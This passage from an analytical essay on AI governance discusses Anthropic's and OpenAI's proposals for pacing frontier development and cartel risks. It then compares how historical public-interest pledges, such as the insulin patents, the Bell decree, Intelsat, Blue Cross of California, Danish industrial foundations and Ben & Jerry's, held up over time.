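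Yet Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, and began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

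Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, but outsiders can't check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic still released new models on 22 September and 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there carries legal risk. METR could perhaps settle this by confirming the dates.

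Tech Trenches also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time in this industry, but holding a model back is more likely to reduce a developer's sales than to slow its technical progress, because its own researchers can keep using the model.

Anthropic wants the law to require more restraint than the company has adopted on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. He suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The difference is a rough measure of how much the company thinks competition limits the restraint it can exercise alone. Amodei still calls a full stop "both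 infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which it would also judge for itself.

### Limits that everyone shares

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wants evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

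OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki had suggested the measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI then published its own scores, which is a small concession because they are useful to competitors.

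A common measure would make cheating easier to spot, as long as every company used the same text. But perplexity scores wouldn't show gains from extra computation or better software, a weakness Goemans and colleagues also see in rules attached to a model. OpenAI suggests using other evaluations alongside perplexity, which might catch those gains. Constantin points out larger gaps. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and mutual restraint in the game depends on both detection and a penalty.

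### Whether cooperation would create a cartel

An agreement among the leading companies could produce the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would burden newcomers and protect Anthropic. It adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an industry should police itself, and notes that the proposal to slow the race comes from the head of the company that is winning it.

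A cap on capability lets challengers catch up, but a cap on the rate of improvement can protect the leader. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some test and a challenger's scores 80. If nobody may exceed 110, the challenger can catch up. If nobody may gain more than 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead for as long as the rule lasts. OpenAI's thresholds look more like a cap on capability, although a rich company could find it easier to prove that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's waiting period would slow the leader most if it covered only models that advance the frontier, but it would preserve the existing order if it covered every powerful model.

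Because a private agreement to delay products could breach competition law, Amodei's September plan included an antitrust waiver. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one and pointed to the "safety cases" it now writes before major training runs. He is right that a company doesn't need a waiver for steps it takes alone, but a mutual promise to stay below a limit could still breach the law. A government could avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself.

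The stop-and-assist clause would be an even harder case, because one leading developer would leave the market and give its resources to another. Such help could also bring AGI sooner. In Kapelko's model, companies that pool their chips and data reach deployment faster, leaving less time for safety research. He proposes a voluntary broker that would charge a fee on these deals and spend it on alignment research, but the scheme fails if that research also speeds up capabilities.

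### A delay that costs first place

Anthropic's next decision could be a better test than anything in 2026. It plans to begin pretraining in January. Suppose its security work is unfinished by then and OpenAI has just released a stronger model. No incident or law would force Anthropic to wait, and its new shareholders would see it losing customers. If it waited anyway, and METR confirmed both the original plan and the reason for the delay, it would be hard to argue that the company was only pretending to slow down, because it would have let a rival pass it.

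For OpenAI, the equivalent would be to name a rival that meets the Charter's conditions and transfer computing power to it before either company had AGI. A smaller test would come if OpenAI's next model were about to cross a capability threshold it had already published, its staff couldn't yet monitor the model reliably, and no other developer had agreed to the limit. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. To act on that, it would have to stop while its competitors continued.

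## How similar pledges fared in other industries

No frontier developer has yet had to share AGI or the profits from it, so the companies' record can't show whether they would keep the pledge. Older industries have longer records. Scientists, governments and company founders have promised that something valuable would serve the public and not just its owner, and one of those promises is more than a century old.

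### Insulin

In April 1922 a team at the University of Toronto had a treatment for diabetes and wanted any competent manufacturer to be free to make it. They asked the university to hold a patent, and had to justify the request because the norms of the time forbade academics and doctors to patent medical inventions (Cassier and Sinding, 2008, *Patenting in the public interest*). In a letter to the university's president, quoted in Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, the team wrote that the patent's only purpose was to stop anyone else from taking one out. Once they had published the method, anyone could prepare the extract but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly".

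Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip transferred their patent rights to insulin to the University of Toronto's governors on 1 January 1923. The archive's record of the *Assignment to the Governors of the University of Toronto* (1923) lists the price as one dollar, though in other accounts each man received a dollar. The university extended the patent to 25 countries and set up an Insulin Committee to manage it. It also offered the British patent to the Medical Research Council.

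Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Resurrections in Toronto* reports that the team lost the ability to make potent insulin for a time, and could make only a few cubic centimetres when they recovered it. They needed a manufacturer with money and engineers, so the university gave the American company Eli Lilly exclusive rights in the United States for an experimental period, then licensed its competitors. This gave Lilly a temporary monopoly in the largest market, but the university could still keep its promise to prevent a lasting one because it held the patent itself.

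The promise covered only the original process. American patents then lasted 17 years, so the main one expired in 1940, and companies later developed and patented better forms of insulin. Three companies now make most of the world's supply. Insulin Nation, a publication for people with diabetes, accuses manufacturers of raising prices much faster than their costs and of using long legal battles to delay generic versions of long-acting insulin. The publication advocates for patients, but the later patents did make such battles possible.

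An open-weight licence has the same limit, because it doesn't cover a developer's next model. Insulin was also much easier to share than AGI would be. The drug's inventors had no shareholders, and a competent drug company with the recipe could make insulin without anything as scarce as AI chips.

### Bell's patents

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, agreed to share its inventions only to settle a government lawsuit. The government sued in 1949, accusing the company of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and wanted to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. AT&T settled in January 1956. In return for keeping Western Electric, it agreed to stay out of most other businesses and to license all its existing patents free of charge. These roughly 7,800 patents included many from Bell Labs, the laboratory that invented the transistor.

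The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order. AT&T could not change it without going back to the judge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) used patent citations to measure how much later inventors used Bell's work. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of these later inventions. Citations to Bell's patents might have risen even without the decree, for example because electronics was booming, so the study matched each Bell patent with other companies' patents of the same age and technical field, and compared citations to the two groups before and after the decree.

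In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase in citations to Bell's patents at 17%, or about 170 more for every 1,000 the patents would otherwise have received. Most of the increase came from young and small companies, which were the least able to negotiate with AT&T or pay it. Some of it may have come from inventors who would have built on someone else's technology if Bell's hadn't been free, in which case the net gain to innovation would be smaller than 17%.

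The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still owned the telephone network and bought its equipment from Western Electric. A start-up could use Bell's patents for free to make a better hearing aid and sell it to anyone, but it would have found almost no buyers for a better telephone switch. Watzinger and colleagues concluded that compulsory licensing does little to open a market that the dominant company can close by other means.

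That conclusion applies fairly directly to AI. Forcing a developer to publish its models would probably help thousands of companies that use AI in medicine or farming. It would do less for a company trying to compete at the frontier if the leading developer still controlled the chips and the customers. Regulators in 1956 also knew exactly what AT&T was giving up, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. Model weights don't have to be published, so if a developer kept its best model secret, regulators might not know what it was giving up.

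### Intelsat

Intelsat began with a United Nations principle that satellite communication should be available to every nation without discrimination. Its legal basis was a treaty that 85 countries had concluded by 1971 and that took effect in 1973. The members jointly owned the satellites through an organisation that had to connect poor and remote countries as well as profitable ones. Intelsat is the only one of the six cases in which governments owned the technology together, as they would own an international AI laboratory.

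By the late 1980s private companies were launching satellites. They complained that it was almost impossible to compete with Intelsat because it had treaty status and was owned by the telephone companies that were also its customers. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that Intelsat's own decision-makers also came to favour privatisation because it would let them act faster. Intelsat's business decisions were slow because they needed agreement among more than 100 countries.

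Congress then passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), which aimed at "fully privatizing" Intelsat and gave American regulators a say in whether the privatised company could keep serving the United States. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) complained that the act let one country impose its will about public ownership on the other 145. That is a little unfair, since many members also wanted the change, but only the United States could set the timetable by passing a domestic law.

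Intelsat transferred its assets to a private company on 18 July 2001 and gave its former owners shares. Private equity firms bought the company in early 2005.

The members kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO (2025), to make sure the private company went on serving everyone. It has 149 member states, and its role now extends to SES, the satellite company that bought Intelsat in July 2025. *Communication Breakdown?*, a law journal article, concluded that the privatisation was unlikely to undermine universal connections between countries. By then cables and rival satellites gave most countries other ways to connect, so the duty to serve everyone had become easier to meet.

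Intelsat's joint ownership lasted 28 years, and its promise of access outlived that ownership by at least 24. That is a good result for people who care mainly about access, but it should worry anyone who expects an international laboratory to keep control of AGI widely shared. Intelsat lost its joint ownership after private competitors caught up and its most powerful member, the United States, lost interest. An international AI laboratory would face private competitors from its first day, and most of the strongest are in the United States, which passed the law against Intelsat's joint ownership.

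### California's health insurers

Nonprofit health insurers in California paid no tax on the understanding that they served the public. If one became a for-profit company, state law required it to give charity, over time, the equivalent of its full value. About 25 had converted by 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

Blue Cross of California got around the rule in 1993 by moving most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and selling some of WellPoint's shares to investors for $517 million. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, explains that Blue Cross had not itself converted, so it could claim that it owed the public nothing yet. State regulators approved the plan without requiring a formal transfer to charity.

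In 1994, the Department of Corporations changed its mind and decided that the deal had failed to protect charitable assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million, but the commissioner, Gary Mendoza, refused because he thought the sum was far below the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. That September, under pressure from the state and consumer groups, Blue Cross proposed a charity with more than $2 billion.

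WellPoint also needed Mendoza's approval for a planned $1.89 billion merger, although the Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that few people expected him to block it. In 1996 Blue Cross gave all its assets, over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, to two new foundations, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). Its first offer had been about 3% of that amount.

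The regulator also influenced who would spend the money. Independent consultants advised him on the company's value and the foundations' governance. Under the 1995 plan, the larger foundation would have 11 new directors and nine from Blue Cross, and the department could reject six nominees across the two boards. The California Endowment, one of the two foundations, still has more than $3 billion and funds health programmes across the state.

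This case is the closest legal parallel to OpenAI's. It is good evidence that public officials can protect charitable assets, but it also shows that the same office can approve a bad deal before rejecting one.

WellPoint's case differs from OpenAI's in two important ways. WellPoint's shares traded on a stock exchange, so anyone could estimate what the nonprofit's 80% stake was worth, whereas OpenAI was unlisted when its charity accepted 26%, and most of the value at issue depended on technology nobody had built. Also, California secured the money by letting the company give up its mission. The new foundations pay for clinics, but they don't decide what WellPoint's successor charges for insurance. A similar settlement would do little for reformers who want the public to have a say in how AGI is used.

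### Danish foundations

The founder of the Carlsberg brewery left it to a foundation that pays for scientific research. The Novo Nordisk Foundation similarly controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its income largely on science. Both are industrial foundations, self-governing charities that own businesses. Such foundations have no members or shareholders, nobody can buy them, and they need official approval to make important changes to their charters.

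Foundations that own companies are common in Denmark. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations, of which about 400 matter economically because they own companies. These foundations usually promise that the business will stay independent and that its profits will support a public purpose, but they don't promise that anyone may copy the product or buy it cheaply.

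The need to raise capital has put pressure on foundation ownership. Carlsberg's foundation originally had to own more than half of the company. In 2007 it changed its charter, with official approval, so that it could hold as little as a quarter of the shares if it kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of a British brewer. Novo Nordisk's foundation is in a similar position, with about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. Both foundations are much older than any AI company and hold about the same share of the profits as the OpenAI Foundation.

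Foundations that control companies also use their power. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to replace its members, and the chair and six other directors stepped down. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company's board. Weissman's complaint that OpenAI's charity had never imposed its values on the business would not apply to this foundation, though the dispute was about commercial performance rather than a public purpose.

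Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. The result surprised Thomsen. Economists had expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody in charge of them profits personally from good management. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies also survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often.

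The evidence is encouraging but has several weaknesses. A list of the largest companies leaves out those that shrank or failed. Founders also tend to give a foundation a business that has already proved itself. Carlsberg was nearly 30 years old when its founder created the foundation, so foundation ownership may be a result of the company's durability as much as a cause. Foundation-owned companies replace managers less often, which could reflect patience or a failure to remove bad managers. In a *Corrigendum*, Thomsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, had helped fund the research. The grants guaranteed the researchers' freedom, but readers of the original article should have been told about them.

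*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from several countries, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

A foundation can keep control of a company for generations while outside investors own most of the shares, as at Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. This is the best historical support for the view that a charity should control a frontier AI company. But unlike OpenAI, Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg could grow largely out of their own profits, and companies like them tend to borrow less than others. Novo Nordisk is one of the three companies that make most of the world's insulin, and a foundation has controlled it throughout the disputes over insulin prices. This suggests that charity control does not by itself make a product affordable.

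### Ben & Jerry's

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a social mission and ordinary shareholders when Unilever offered to buy it in April 2000. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, would have preferred to stay independent. But Unilever offered $43.60 a share, nearly 25% above the market price, and shareholders pressed them to sell, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000).

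The company's directors got unusual terms in exchange. The merger agreement, published as Law Insider's *Exhibit (2)(b)*, set up an 11-member board on which Unilever's side chose only the chief executive and one other director. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It could also block new products, marketing or uses of the trademark that a majority reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Sitting directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of that director's group asked in writing.

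Unilever kept the powers that matter most in running a business. It chose the chief executive after consulting two directors and had the final say on the annual business plan. If the board wanted a campaign for refugees that Unilever didn't want to pay for, Unilever could leave it out of the budget.

The agreement was also weaker on enforcement than the publicity suggested. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The April 2000 text let two people sue only over listed matters, such as the living wage, Ben & Jerry's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded suppliers. The list left out the clauses on the social mission, which only the parties to the agreement could enforce, so Ben & Jerry's would have had to sue its own owner.

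Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in July 2022, after Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections. The parties had agreed in the contract that any breach would cause irreparable damage and justify a court order. But a judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer such damage. The two sides later settled.

The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements on Gaza. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had to leave because of a new nine-year limit on directors' service, which counted years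 already served.

Whether Magnum could do this is still in dispute. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing, relies on the clause that forbids removing an independent director unless the others request it in writing. Magnum describes its changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". It could argue that refusing to renew a director's one-year term is not removal. But the agreement also requires the owner to elect the candidates the directors nominate, so the wording seems to favor the directors.

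Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum also stopped funding the foundation, which joined the lawsuit in March. The merger agreement gives Magnum more discretion over this funding. The company had to make charitable contributions for ten years, starting at $1.1 million a year, but after that it could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

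In August a judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but let several claims about corporate control continue. Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told VTDigger that the dispute was about whether the company would still take stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The company also points to its recent campaigns on voting rights and immigration enforcement (Food Processing, 2026, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*), so the mission has not disappeared. In October the founders were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares, but Magnum told Reuters that the brand was not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream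 brand*).

The contract gave the board real influence for more than two decades, which is longer than most corporate promises last. It began to fail when the board wanted to say things that embarrassed the owner. The board's independence depended on a contract with a company that held all the shares, hired the chief executive and could afford years of litigation. Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position, because their power comes from a share and Anthropic has no parent company. DeepMind is the closer parallel, and it got even less protection from Google.

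### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who enforced the promise | Did the need for capital grow? | Could insiders change the terms alone? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | The university, as owner of the patent | Yes, and licensed manufacturers met it | No | Open access to the original process |
| Bell's patents | The Justice Department and a court | Yes, but telephone customers paid | No | Free use of existing patents |
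| Intelsat | Member governments | Yes, as private rivals invested | Yes, if enough members agreed | Access, but not shared ownership |
| Blue Cross of California | A state regulator | Yes, and WellPoint sold shares | Only until the regulator reversed himself | Money for charity, but not control |
| Danish foundations | The foundations, under state supervision | Yes, at Carlsberg | No, important changes need approval | Control, and money for research |
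| Ben & Jerry's | Its own directors, in court | Not the main pressure | In dispute | Influence for about two decades |

The promises held best when someone outside the business had to agree to any change. A university had that power over insulin, a judge over Bell's patents, and a public authority over the Danish foundations. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner could change the board first and argue about the contract afterwards. Requiring outside consent did not guarantee a good result. California's regulators at first approved the Blue Cross plan even though it gave the public nothing, but they could correct their mistake because the company still needed their permission for other things.

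The need to raise capital explains less about why such pledges fail than critics of OpenAI might expect. Carlsberg raised a great deal of capital while its foundation kept voting control. Ben & Jerry's was sold because its shareholders wanted a good price, and its board lost influence 20 years later for reasons that had little to do with raising money. The outcome seems to depend on whether investors receive votes with their shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been careful about that.

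Promises of money or access were also easier to keep than promises about control. A regulator can count $3.2 billion, and a manufacturer knows whether it has a licence. Promises about control lasted only in Denmark, where the foundation holds the votes itself and is supervised under Danish law.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and these six are not a fair sample. All of them left court papers, archives or famous products behind, while a company that dropped its mission quietly would be hard to find. xAI's change of legal status, for example, was hard to find for more than a year. If 100 companies had adopted structures like these and 80 had abandoned them within a decade without a lawsuit, someone searching for examples today would mostly find the other 20 and conclude that such structures work. The true failure rate is probably higher than the table suggests.

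### How AI is different

AI costs far more than anything in these cases. Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's cash shortfall for 2026 averages more than that every three days. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap only slightly. A foundation that controls a profitable brewery can wait for better terms when investors ask for voting rights, but OpenAI's foundation may not be able to.

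The older disputes also moved slowly. The government's case against AT&T took seven years, and California needed about three to obtain the full value of Blue Cross. The delay did little harm because the patents and the insurance business still existed when the disputes ended. In AI, the leading company could change several times in three years, or one company's lead could grow too large for anyone to overcome.

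The possibility that one AI company gains a decisive lead weakens the comparison most. AT&T was one of the largest companies in the world in 1956, but it needed the government's permission to raise its prices, and WellPoint needed Mendoza's signature to complete its merger. Every enforcer who succeeded controlled something the company needed. AI developers still need chips, electricity, customers and access to markets, so governments have similar leverage over them today. A company that reached AGI well before anyone else might need much less from its regulators, and it could offer them a lot in return for leaving it alone.
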